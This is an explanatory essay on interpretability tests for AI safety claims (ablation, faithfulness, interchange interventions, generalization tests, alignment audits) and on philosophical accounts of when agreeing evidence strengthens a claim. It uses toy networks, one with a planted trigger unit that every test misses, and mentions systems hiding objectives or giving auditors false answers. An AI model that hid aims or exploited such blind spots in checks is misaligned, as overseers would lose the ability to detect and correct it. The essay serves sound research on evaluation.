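# How to weigh conflicting interpretability tests when making a safety claim about an AI system

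## Which tests are at issue, and how can they disagree about one network?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image generators. The field exists because engineers write only a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers (the network's weights) until the outputs come out right. Nobody writes the method the finished network uses to get from an input to an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what such systems can do and what people understand about how they do it.

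Researchers work on the gap by proposing an explanation of something a network does and then testing that explanation. The results matter outside research when someone wants to use them to support a safety claim, meaning a statement about an AI system that people would rely on in deciding whether to train, release or use it. For instance, a developer might claim that its model can no longer give instructions for making a nerve agent. Several kinds of test bear on such claims, and a verdict is the result of one test of one claim about one network. Verdicts sometimes conflict because a researcher has made a mistake, but flawless tests can also disagree, even about a network of three units, as the example at the end of this section shows.

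### What there is to explain

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer contains units that multiply the numbers they receive by their weights, add up the products and apply a simple rule to the total, such as passing it on if it is positive and outputting zero otherwise. A unit's output is called its activation. The weights are fixed after training, but activations vary with the input. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment of a text. Its layers also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and its final layer gives every possible next word or fragment a score called a logit.

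A network's weights and activations sit in a computer's memory, so anyone who has the weights can read any activation and overwrite it mid-run. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) contrast this with weather, brains and economies, where no experimenter has comparable control. They also point out that a complete record of the numbers explains nothing to a human reader, so an explanation has to be shorter than the network.

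An algorithm is a procedure with named intermediate variables. A procedure for adding 17 and 25 might add the last digits, set a variable "carry" to 1 if the result is ten or more, and then add the tens and the carry. Whoever proposes this algorithm for a network claims that some part of the network's internal state plays the role of "carry". The alignment map is the function that specifies which part plays which role.

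A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections, proposed as the part that produces a given behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats a circuit as a set of nodes, such as attention heads, and edges in the graph of the network's computation. Much of the literature concerns one task, in which the model has to finish a sentence such as "After Mary and John sat down, John handed a plate to" with the right name, here "Mary". The best-known circuit for this task, in OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 Small, consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. A researcher can have good evidence about which components produce a behaviour without good evidence about the algorithm they carry out, and vice versa.

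### Four kinds of safety claim

The claims people would like to support with such work fall roughly into four kinds:

- Location or removal: the developers know which part of the network produces a behaviour, or they have taken the behaviour out. The nerve agent claim belongs here.
- Mechanism: the developers know how the network computes its answers, for example that a model that screens loan applications works from income and debt and never from a stand-in for race.
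- New inputs: the system will behave well in situations that nobody tried.
- No hidden objective: the system has no aim or behavioural tendency that it fails to disclose when asked.

Evidence that a particular part of a model refuses dangerous requests does not show that the model will keep refusing them. A developer may confuse these two claims, but the second is about new inputs and needs its own evidence.

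### Ablation and faithfulness

Ablation tests a component by putting it out of action, much as neuroscientists infer the function of a brain region from what an injured patient can no longer do. The tester runs the network on an input, overwrites the activations of the chosen components with something uninformative, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and compares the output with that of an untouched run. What counts as uninformative is a choice. Write z(x) for a component's activation on input x. Three versions are common:

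- Zero ablation replaces z(x) with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces z(x) with the average of z over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces z(x) with z(x′), the component's value on another input x′ from the set. The tester repeats this with many different x′ and averages what happens to the output.

Zero is the simplest replacement, but it may have no special meaning for a given component, and inserting it can push the network into states that no real input produces. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal operation. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they also delete less, because they remove only the information that varies across the chosen set of inputs. If every input is an English sentence about two people, these methods leave the English grammar in place and disturb only the names. The choice of inputs therefore partly determines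 what the test measures.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes mean ablation, which inserts one average activation, from resample ablation, which inserts many real activations and averages their effects. For a unit that outputs 0 on half of all inputs and 1 on the other half, mean ablation inserts 0.5, a value the unit never takes.

To test a whole circuit, researchers turn the procedure around and ablate everything outside it. If the circuit really does the work, the network should perform about as well as before. Faithfulness puts a number on this:

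F = (m_C − m_empty) / (m_M − m_empty)

Here m measures performance on the task, often as the gap in logits between the right answer and a wrong one. Its value is m_M for the full network, m_C when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and m_empty when every component is ablated. Suppose the gap is 4 for the full network, 3.4 for the circuit, and 1 with everything ablated. Then F = (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the performance lost when every component is ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of it, and 1 means that the circuit matches the full network.

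Faithfulness scores can also exceed 1. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an automatically found circuit for the Mary-and-John task with F = 1.486 under mean ablation. Such a circuit outperforms the full network because, on balance, the parts left out push against the right answer. Whether that is a good result depends on what the circuit is for, so Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two measures, each taken over circuits of many sizes. One gives higher scores to circuits that raise performance. The other penalises scores above or below 1, and they recommend it when the aim is to explain everything the model does on the task, including bad behaviour.

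A second metric, completeness, helps detect circuits that leave something out. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it alongside faithfulness. Completeness is the same ratio, computed after ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the network. If the circuit contains everything that matters, performance should fall to the level of the fully ablated network. An ideal circuit therefore has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so, confusingly, a lower completeness score is better.

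A faithfulness score means little unless you know which type of ablation produced it. Zhang and colleagues scored the same 26-head circuit, on the same model and task, at 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation.

### Interchange interventions

Ablation shows whether the network uses a component. It does not show what the component's state stands for, and Geiger and colleagues make the same complaint about ablation studies of concepts: they try to establish whether a model uses a concept and leave open how. Interchange interventions go after the "how". The tester swaps an internal state between two inputs and checks whether the output changes in the way the proposed algorithm predicts. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with the "carry" variable:

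1. Choose a base input, 17 + 25, and a source input, 30 + 47.
2. Work out the variable on the source. Since 0 + 7 is less than ten, carry = 0.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but force carry to 0. The forgotten carry turns 42 into 32.
4. Run the network on the source and save the activations that the alignment map assigns to "carry". Then run the network on the base and overwrite those activations with the saved ones.
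5. Compare the two outputs. If the network now outputs 32, the trial is a match. If it still outputs 42, or anything else, the trial is a miss.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of matches over many base and source pairs:

IIA = (pairs where the network after the swap gives the algorithm's output after the swap) / (all pairs)

A match here is stronger evidence than a correct sum, because the network has to give the specific wrong answer that a forgotten carry would cause. Few other explanations predict 32.

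If the algorithm matches the network under every such intervention, and the alignment map respects the rest of the network's workings, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand for which this holds exactly. Its input is a row of four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The output should be "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm's two variables are "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches". There are 81 possible inputs, so swapping in a variable's value from a single source input allows 81 × 81 = 6,561 trials for each variable, and the network passes all of them.

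Language models do less well. Mueller and colleagues tried distributed alignment search, which learns the alignment map from examples by looking for directions in the activations that make the swaps work. For the "carry" variable, it reached an IIA of 65% at the best layer of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B and 35% at the best layer of Google's smaller Gemma-2 2B. For the variable "which answer to output" in multiple-choice science questions, it reached 99% at the best layer of the Llama model. These scores exclude every trial in which the model got the base or the source wrong, so they describe only how the models succeed. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) notes that intermediate variables can be inconsistent with the algorithm while every output matches, so even a perfect score would not prove that the network implements the algorithm.

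The swap is the same operation on the network as a resample ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists both names for one technique. The purpose and the scoring differ. An ablation tester overwrites a state to see whether anything breaks, while an interchange tester predicts exactly what the new output should be. What a swap tests also depends largely on the choice of inputs. If the base is "The Colosseum is in" and the source is "The Louvre is in", the swap changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of fact. If the source is instead an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same swap tests where the model stores the language.

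Heimersheim and Nanda also distinguish two directions of patching, which means overwriting activations with ones saved from another run. A tester can copy activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't and look for what restores it, which shows that the copied activations are sufficient. Or the tester can copy activations from the run without the behaviour into the run with it and look for what breaks it, which shows that the overwritten activations were necessary. Neither result implies the other, and the first toy network below depends on this.

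### Generalization tests and alignment audits

A generalization test measures how far a network's performance falls when its inputs change, without intervening on the network's internals. The tester starts with a reference set of inputs, such as those used in training or in the analysis of a circuit, and changes them systematically to produce out-of-distribution inputs. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests for five language tasks on a small Llama model. On a task that asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds, accuracy fell from 96% to 80% when the prompt contained typing errors, and to 91% when it used another currency sign. On the Mary-and-John task, rewording the sentences reduced accuracy from 98% to 71%. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that hurt performance,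 so these figures illustrate the test but don't estimate how much accuracy usually falls.

Behavioural tests cannot cover every possible input of a language task because there are far too many combinations, so a tester learns only about the kinds of change they thought to make.

Here "generalization test" always means a test of the network's own behaviour. This literature also uses "generalization" for a property of the explanation. For example, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that scores circuits on six measures, has a generalization score for whether a circuit found on one task still works on a related task.

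In an alignment audit, people search a system for concerning behaviour or aims without being told what to look for. They may only be able to converse with the system, or they may also have its weights and training data, and they can use any of the tests above. They then either name a tendency and give their evidence or report that they found nothing, with no formula for deciding. Finding nothing is hard to interpret by itself, because the system may have no concerning tendencies or the audit may have missed them. The nearest thing to a score is how often auditors find a known tendency that was planted in a system.

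### Two toy networks

Two networks small enough to check by hand show that tests can disagree even without the noise and disputed choices of real experiments.

Network A takes two numbers, x and y, and should output 1 if x is larger and 0 otherwise. Its two identical hidden units each output 1 if x − y is positive and 0 otherwise. The output unit adds their activations and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1, so it outputs 1 if either hidden unit does. The proposed algorithm has a single variable, "x is larger", and outputs its value. Assume that x is larger in half of the test inputs.

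The network generalizes perfectly to inputs a thousand times larger, because subtraction works the same way for six-digit numbers as for small ones. Zero ablation of one hidden unit doesn't change any answer, because its duplicate still works. Mean ablation doesn't either. The ablated unit contributes 0.5, so the total is 0.5 or 1.5, and the output unit still fires in the right cases.

Now swap the activation of one hidden unit between a base and a source input, and leave the duplicate alone. There are four cases, according to whether x is larger in the base and in the source:

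| Base value | Source value | Swapped unit | Untouched unit | Network's output | Algorithm's prediction | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

When the four combinations of base and source values are equally common, swapping one unit gives an IIA of 75%. The swap fails only when the base value is 1 and the source value is 0, because it switches one unit off while the duplicate keeps the output on. Swapping both units together makes the output match the source every time, which raises IIA to 100%.

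The same table can be read as a resample ablation, but the harm then appears in a different case. A resample ablation is harmless when the answer stays the same, so the harmful case is base 0 and source 1, where the swapped-in activation causes a false alarm. Ablating one unit therefore changes nothing under zero or mean ablation, but resample ablation makes a quarter of the answers wrong. Faithfulness also depends on the type of ablation. Suppose the circuit is one hidden unit and the output, and the measure m is accuracy. The full network scores 100%, and with both units ablated it scores 50%. If the other unit is zero-ablated, the circuit scores 100% and F = 1. If the other unit is resample-ablated, the circuit scores 75% and F = (75 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.5. The circuit's completeness under zero ablation is 1, the worst possible value, because removing the circuit does no harm.

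Network A is the either-or case that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, in which breaking one of two parallel parts has no effect but restoring either one brings the behaviour back. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) generalises this to any number of redundant parts. Patching one of them can flip a decision that no single ablation can flip, and a researcher who ran only one of the two experiments would report an anomaly. Redundancy also occurs in real models. In GPT-2 Small, backup heads take over part of the work when a researcher ablates one of the heads that supply the name.

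Network B adds two single digits. It has 100 hidden units, one for each pair from (0, 0) to (9, 9). The unit for (3, 4) outputs 1 when the inputs are 3 and 4, outputs 0 otherwise, and connects to an answer slot marked 7. If no hidden unit fires, the network gives no answer. The proposed algorithm has one variable, "sum", and outputs its value.

If the base is 3 + 4, the source is 2 + 6, and we swap in the source's whole hidden layer, the network outputs 8. The algorithm also outputs 8 when its variable takes the source value. The two match for all 10,000 combinations of base and source, so IIA is 100%. But this score shows only that the network gets the source right, because the output depends only on the hidden layer, and replacing the whole layer turns the base run into the source run. Mueller and colleagues include this kind of swap among their baselines, under the name "full vector".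 It does well at some layers of real models but poorly on average, because their algorithm has two variables and one undivided vector has to stand for both. The test doesn't reveal this weakness when the algorithm has only one variable.

Zero ablation of the unit for (3, 4) removes the answer to 3 + 4 and leaves the other 99 sums intact. The network fails on every sum with a two-digit input because it has no unit for that sum. Adding and looking up a stored answer give identical results on the 100 digit pairs, so the interchange test, which swaps only among those pairs, can't distinguish them. The two first differ when an input is 10.

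| Test | Network A (compares numbers) | Network B (stores sums) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization test | correct on numbers of any size | no answer for any two-digit number |
| Zero ablation of one hidden unit | no answer changes | 1 input in 100 breaks |
| Faithfulness of a one-unit circuit (zero ablation) | 1 | 0.01 |
| IIA, one hidden unit swapped | 75% | under 7% |
| IIA, whole hidden layer swapped | 100% | 100% |

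(The figure under 7% for network B is close to pure chance. Swapping one of its units usually does nothing, and two random digit pairs share a sum 6.7% of the time.)

Suppose a developer wants to claim that an ability has been removed from a network. Network B suits this claim, because deleting one unit removes 3 + 4 with no side effects. In network A, the comparison survives the deletion of either unit, so a developer who deleted one and announced that the ability was gone would be wrong. If the claim is about new inputs, network A is the safer choice. The whole-layer swap sounds the most like a check on how the networks compute, but it gives both the same perfect score.

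Neither network contains anything for an audit to find, so suppose we add to network A a third hidden unit that forces the output to 1 whenever y is exactly 7,777. A generalization test on a thousand random pairs of numbers up to a million has about one chance in a thousand of including that value. Ablating the new unit changes nothing on ordinary inputs, and swapping the two original units still gives an IIA of 100%. Someone reading the weights without suspecting anything would notice the odd unit within a minute, but only because there are just three units to read. The test results are all accurate, but perfect scores on comparison, large numbers and swapped states don't rule out a planted exception, because none of those tests involved the number 7,777.

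## When does agreement between tests strengthen a claim?

Researchers usually trust a claim more when ablation and interchange intervention both support it than when they have run only one of the two tests. Philosophers of science call checking a claim by several partly independent means robustness analysis. They have argued since the 1960s about how much such agreement strengthens a claim, mostly because they disagree about what counts as independent. Several interpretability tests work by the same operation, so it is unclear how independent they are.

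### Independent lies

The idea took its modern form in ecology. Every mathematical model of an animal population simplifies, so a biologist who gets an interesting result from one model can't tell whether it comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, suggested treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption and simplify in different ways. If they agree, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Levins, who wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", called such a result a robust theorem.

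The standard example is the Volterra principle: a poison that kills predators and prey in the same proportion leaves more prey and fewer predators. In the simplest model, the numbers of prey (x) and predators (y) change at these rates:

x′ = αx − βxy

y′ = −γy + δxy

Here α is the growth rate of the prey, γ is the death rate of the predators, and β and δ set how much each encounter reduces the prey population and increases the predator population. Neither population changes when there are x = γ/δ prey and y = α/β predators. A poison that kills both species at rate k lowers α to α − k and raises γ to γ + k. The balance point for prey then rises to x = (γ + k)/δ, and the one for predators falls to y = (α − k)/β. The model falsely assumes that prey cannot take cover. Lehtinen recounts in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that modellers later dropped this assumption and still derived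 the Volterra principle.

Psychologists had worked on a similar problem a few years before Levins. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several traits with each of several methods and comparing all the correlations. Suppose researchers measure sociability and honesty, each with a self-report questionnaire and with ratings from colleagues. The two measures of sociability should agree, and they should correlate more strongly than the questionnaire's scores for sociability and honesty do. If the two questionnaire scores correlate at 0.7 and the two measures of sociability at only 0.4, the questionnaire is mostly measuring something else, such as how favorably people like to present themselves. Levins asked only that different methods give the same result, while Campbell and Fiske also wanted each method to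 give different results for different traits.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, drew on both traditions and turned them into a general procedure. In paraphrase, Wimsatt tells researchers to:

1. Examine a variety of independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something.
2. Look for whatever stays the same across their results.
3. Work out the range of methods over which it stays the same, and the conditions on which that depends.
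4. Analyse and explain any relevant cases in which it does not stay the same.

A researcher who stops after step 2 has a list of agreeing results but does not know how far the agreement extends. Wimsatt also warned of pseudo-robustness, where methods agree because they share a hidden source of error. His example was a series of mathematical models by different biologists, all of which implied that natural selection between groups of animals rarely matters. A 1978 review found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that favoured this conclusion.

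Laboratory tests can also agree because they share a method. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes the mesosome, a structure that biologists in the 1950s and 1960s believed they had found inside bacteria. They saw it with electron and light microscopes, after several kinds of chemical fixing, and in many species. Biochemists purified it and spent years looking for its function. Most scientists now think it was an artefact, and the lines of evidence for it had relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples.

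A claim can still be true when the tests supporting it share a step. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that a substance which changes one type of bacterium into another is DNA. Critics fairly objected that all six relied on the same purified extract, which might contain up to 5% undetected protein, but the claim was right.

### Can agreeing models confirm anything?

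Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that Levins had described a form of confirmation that uses no observations. If biologists know that at least one of their models is true, then anything all the models imply is also true. But biologists rarely know this, and if every model is false, the models may agree only because of something they have in common. Levins's method guarantees that they have something in common, since it requires a shared assumption.

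Lehtinen restates the objection in terms of probability. The chance of seeing the data if a result R is true stays the same however many models imply R, so adding models doesn't make the data support R any better. McLoone, Orzack and Sober (2025) have since added that a perfect reasoner, who already knew everything that follows from each set of assumptions, would learn nothing from another derivation. Lehtinen answers that no modeller is such a reasoner. Nor is anyone with a copy of a network's weights, because the result of every ablation follows from the weights, but nobody can work it out without running the network.

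Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, replied to Orzack and Sober by arguing that the analysis supports a conditional statement, that other things being equal, the result follows if the structure the models share is present. In the Volterra case, the shared structure is that more predators slow the growth of the prey, while more prey speed the growth of the predators. The agreement makes it more likely that this coupling, rather than the assumption about hiding places, produces the result. Observation is still needed to establish whether a real lake contains the coupling and whether mathematics of this kind represents populations well. Weisberg therefore accepts that agreement can't replace data, but he thinks it shows modellers which conditional statement the existing evidence for their framework supports.

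Lehtinen adds that data can support a robust result indirectly. Climate models, for example, imply both the temperatures scientists have already recorded and future temperatures. If modellers show that both results depend on the effect of carbon dioxide, and that neither depends on a particular treatment of clouds, the records support the forecast more strongly than before.

Orzack and Sober's objection has less force against tests of a neural network, because the tester experiments on the network itself and every result is an observation. It still has some force, because a network with half its attention heads fixed at their average outputs is a simplified stand-in for the one that will be released. The fixed averages are what Levins called a lie, meaning a false simplifying assumption. When three differently ablated versions agree about a circuit, the researcher still has to ask whether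 the ablation itself produced the agreement.

### Independent in what sense?

Agreement between tests does not always strengthen a claim, even when the tests work in different ways. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that biologists can trust what they see through several types of microscope because the types rely on unrelated "chunks of physics". Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence, and they use an invented murder case to show that it is not enough for agreement to strengthen a claim.

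Half of the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. The detective finds a blond hair and some type A blood, both certainly the murderer's. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood. Among the others, 40% have each feature. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, against 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. This happens because of how the two features are distributed among the suspects, even though hair analysis and blood typing are unrelated methods.

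A similar problem arises with Network A from the previous section, which compares two numbers with two identical hidden units. Suppose a researcher claims that exactly one unit does the comparing, and the main alternative is that the work is spread over many units. Patching either unit alone restores the comparison, and each result on its own would support the claim equally well. Together, the two results refute the claim because they show that there are two such units.

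Stegenga and Menon's remedy is conditional probabilistic independence. Write H for the claim and E₁ and E₂ for two results that each support it. The condition is that

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

and that the same equation holds if H is false. In words, once you know whether the claim is true, the result of one test tells you nothing more about the result of the other. When this holds, two supporting results always support the claim more than either does alone.

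### What shared errors cost

The likelihood ratio of a pass is the probability that a true claim passes, divided by the probability that a false one does. A test that passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones has a ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. By Bayes' theorem, a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio. If the odds start even, one pass raises them to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%.

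Conditional independence lets the ratios multiply. Two independent passes give 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, or a probability of 95%. If the tests share all their errors, a second pass was certain once the first had happened, so the probability stays at 82%. The remaining doubt is almost four times as large, 18% against 5%. The table adds two cases in between or worse:

| How the two tests are related | Both pass if the claim is true | Both pass if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after two passes |
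|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 4% | 20.25 | 95% |
| Second test repeats the first half the time, and is otherwise independent | 85.5% | 12% | 7.1 | 88% |
| All errors shared | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| The same false claims fool both tests, but true claims fail each by separate accidents | 81% | 20% | 4.05 | 80% |

In the last row, passing both tests supports the claim slightly less than passing one. A true claim can fail the second test by accident, but the second test never catches a false claim that the first test missed. This is plausible, since two noisy tests with the same blind spot would behave this way.

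The 90% and 20% are invented. Measuring real rates for an interpretability test would require trials on networks whose workings the tester already knows, and estimating shared errors would require running both tests on the same claims in such trials. Stegenga and Menon concede that experimenters can seldom check whether their condition holds. They also think philosophers have overstated its value, since it guarantees only some extra support.

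### Ruling out rivals

*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) argues that probabilistic independence doesn't describe what scientists do when they vary their methods. Its main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water. He suspected that the pollen's unusual shape caused the motion, so he tried other plants. He then suspected a force peculiar to living matter, so he tried powdered minerals. All of these samples jittered too. Decades later the physicist Jean Perrin cited such experiments as evidence that the motion comes from inside the fluid, as Einstein's molecular theory implied.

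Brown's experiments were far from independent, because if something about the water or the way he suspended the particles had misled him in one, it would probably have misled him in the others. In Schupbach's view they were still diverse in the way that matters, because each ruled out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not. A new method helps when we would expect the same result again if the claim is true and a different result if a remaining rival is true. The new method may differ from the old in a single detail, as long as the rival depends on that detail.

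A second passing test strengthens a claim more when the rival explanation it rules out was more probable. Suppose that after one test a researcher assigns 50% probability to the claim, 30% to one rival explanation, and 20% to everything else. A second test is certain to fail if that rival is true and certain to pass otherwise. If it passes, the claim's probability rises to 50/70, or 71%. If the rival had started at 2% and everything else at 48%, the claim's probability would have risen only to 50/98, or 51%.

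Lehtinen thinks that Schupbach's formal version proves too little because it assumes that the new result is almost certain if the claim is true. Researchers can be that confident in advance only if the changed detail hardly seemed to matter, and then they learn little by ruling it out. Lehtinen proposes updating rules that don't need this assumption. In the version for models, researchers should become more confident that a result depends on X if they derive it from a new combination of ingredients that includes X. They should become less confident if they derive it without X, and if X was already used in that family of models, they should conclude that the result doesn't need it. They learn a lot if they had seriously suspected that the result depended on the dropped ingredient, and almost nothing if they had expected it to be irrelevant.

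In Lehtinen's version for experiments, repeating the same experiment can also be informative, whereas repeating a derivation never is. Interpretability tests fall between the two. Like a derivation, an ablation repeated with the same weights, inputs and replacement values gives the same score every time. Repeating it on a fresh sample of inputs reduces the noise, as repeating an experiment does, but no number of repeats removes doubts about the replacement method itself.

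Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that Schupbach's account fits Perrin's case but denies that it covers many cases of agreement among models. Suppose two epidemiological models both imply that a measure will wipe out a disease. The fact that the measure works would explain the models' results only if the models were also adequate for finding out whether it works. Researchers therefore have to test the joint claim that the measure works and that both models are adequate. If the models make incompatible assumptions and the difference matters, at most one model can be adequate except by luck, so the joint claim is false from the start. If the difference doesn't matter, both models are bound to give the same result, so the second can't rule anything out.

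Harris illustrates this with rooms of possible witnesses to a murder. In one room, the detective knows that exactly one person saw the crime. If several people name the same suspect without colluding, it becomes more likely that the real witness would name him, so their agreement is evidence against him even though at most one of them saw the crime. Schupbach's account doesn't accommodate this case. In another room, everyone has promised to give the same answer whether or not they saw anything, so a second interview adds no evidence.

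Agreement between zero ablation and resample ablation can strengthen a claim, even though the two methods make incompatible assumptions about what a missing component looks like and perhaps only one is right for a given network. Two software packages that run the same resample ablation on the same inputs should match whether or not the claim is true, so their agreement rules out little more than a programming error.

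Schupbach's question is easier to apply to a network than Stegenga and Menon's condition, because a researcher can usually list other explanations for a pass, while nobody has good estimates of how often two interpretability tests fail together. Harris's single-witness room shows that listing them won't identify every case in which agreement strengthens a claim.

### How independent are the interpretability tests?

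Ablation and interchange interventions both overwrite internal states, and resample ablation does so in exactly the same way as an interchange intervention. If a network reacts strangely to a mixture of states that no real input would produce, that can distort both tests, much as the shared preparation affected the evidence for the mesosome. But Zhang and colleagues got different scores from mean ablation and resample ablation on one circuit, which shows that the two methods don't share all their errors, so agreement between them would add some support to a claim.

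Researchers often find a circuit by patching components one at a time and keeping those that change the answer most. They then check the circuit by patching everything outside it. Both steps use patching, so a circuit that passes has passed only one kind of test, however many sentences the researchers used. If they check the circuit on the same sentences they used to choose its components, a good score is partly a result of that choice. Using new sentences removes this advantage, but the check still relies on patching.

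A generalization test doesn't modify the network, so it can't share the artefacts that overwriting may cause in a swap test. But it measures only outputs, so it is evidence for or against a claim about mechanism only if the researcher first derives a prediction from that claim. For example, if network B adds, it should answer 14 to 10 + 4, but it doesn't. Without such a prediction, good scores on the generalization and swap tests support two different claims and can't reinforce each other.

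The following table sets out what some pairs of tests have in common and which rival explanation their agreement can rule out.

| Pair of tests | What they share | What agreement can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The same patching test in two software packages | operation, inputs, scoring | a programming error |
| Patching to find a circuit, then patching to check it on new sentences | operation, scoring | a fluke of the original sentences |
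| Zero ablation and resample ablation | overwriting, usually inputs | an effect of one replacement value |
| Ablation and interchange intervention | overwriting, usually inputs | a component that affects the answer without carrying the proposed variable |
| Interchange intervention and a generalization test of the algorithm's prediction | often the tester's idea of which inputs matter | an artefact of overwriting |

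The independence of an alignment audit depends on what the auditors use, so an audit has no fixed place in such a table. Two teams that only converse with a system can be misled by the same false answers, but a team that also searches the training data has evidence that doesn't depend on what the system says.

In principle, a tester can easily meet Campbell and Fiske's demand for different results on different things by running the test on a claim that should fail, such as one about a random circuit of the same size or a rival algorithm. The whole-layer swap on network B can't distinguish adding from looking up stored answers, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two and doesn't support adding over lookup.

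Even fully independent tests may not help. Suppose the claim is that network A contains no planted exception like the one for 7,777. A generalization test on a thousand random pairs would miss that exception at least 99.9% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is at most 1.001. Ten independent passes have a combined likelihood ratio of at most about 1.01, which would raise the probability of the claim from 50% to about 50.25%.

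## What follows when tests disagree?

Stegenga (2009) argues in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that different methods mostly don't agree in real research, although advice to use several methods usually assumes that they eventually will. He thinks philosophers overlook this because they read histories of scientific success, where agreement is easy to see in retrospect. He admits that his claim about how often methods disagree is empirical and that his one case study doesn't prove it. Still, the idea of robustness offers little help with discordant evidence, meaning results from different methods that point to different conclusions about the same claim.

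### Masks for a flu pandemic

When Stegenga wrote, epidemiologists did not know how influenza passes between people. Clinicians mostly believed that it takes close contact, because outbreaks almost never spread over long distances the way known airborne viruses do, and doctors and nurses rarely caught influenza from patients unless they had cared for them closely. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought the virus could also travel through the air. They cited an outbreak on an aeroplane that had stood on the ground for hours with an infected passenger on board, where the seats of the people later infected pointed to airborne spread. They also cited experiments from the 1960s in which prisoners breathed the virus through filters of varying porosity. Mathematical models supported airborne spread too, and animal studies gave mixed results.

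Health authorities meanwhile had to choose masks for hospital staff. Surgical masks are cheap and protect well enough against contact transmission, but staff need filtration masks against an airborne virus, and these cost more and must be fitted individually. In 2007 the UK Department of Health decided that the "balance of evidence" pointed to transmission by droplets and contact, but it did not explain how it had weighed the evidence.

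Stegenga distinguishes two problems in such cases. Results are inconsistent when one supports a claim and another supports its denial. They are incongruous when they concern different things, so that telling whether they conflict requires further assumptions. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found that one circuit had a high faithfulness score under mean ablation and a much lower one under resample ablation. These results are inconsistent if the claim is that the circuit recovers at least 90% of the network's performance. A high IIA for a "carry" variable and poor accuracy on sums written out in words are incongruous, because the network may simply read number words badly, in which case its poor accuracy has no bearing on whether it carries.

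Stegenga thinks adding more methods won't resolve the conflict, because having several methods is what produced it. He calls robustness "worse than useless" in these cases. Scientists then have to decide which evidence is most relevant, with no general criteria for doing so. Medicine ranks study designs by quality, with randomised trials at the top, but the philosopher Nancy Cartwright has pointed out that high-quality evidence often has little relevance to the decision at hand. Similarly, the whole-layer swap on network B, the toy network that stores sums, is exact and repeatable but irrelevant to whether the network adds.

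### A theorem about combining rankings

In *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence* (2011), Stegenga turned the complaint about missing rules into mathematics. He borrowed a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow had published in 1950 about elections. Arrow showed that no voting rule can turn individual rankings of three or more candidates into a group ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. Stegenga puts kinds of evidence in place of the voters and hypotheses in place of the candidates. Each kind of evidence ranks the hypotheses from best to worst supported, with ties allowed, and a combining rule turns these rankings into one. The conditions are:

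- Any input: the rule accepts every possible set of rankings.
- Ordered output: the rule always returns a complete ranking without circles. If it puts H₁ above H₂ and H₂ above H₃, it also puts H₁ above H₃.
- Unanimity: if every kind of evidence puts H₁ above H₂, so does the rule.
- Independence: the rule's ordering of H₁ and H₂ depends only on how each kind of evidence orders those two, whatever it does with other hypotheses.
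- No dictator: there is no kind of evidence whose ranking the rule copies in every case.

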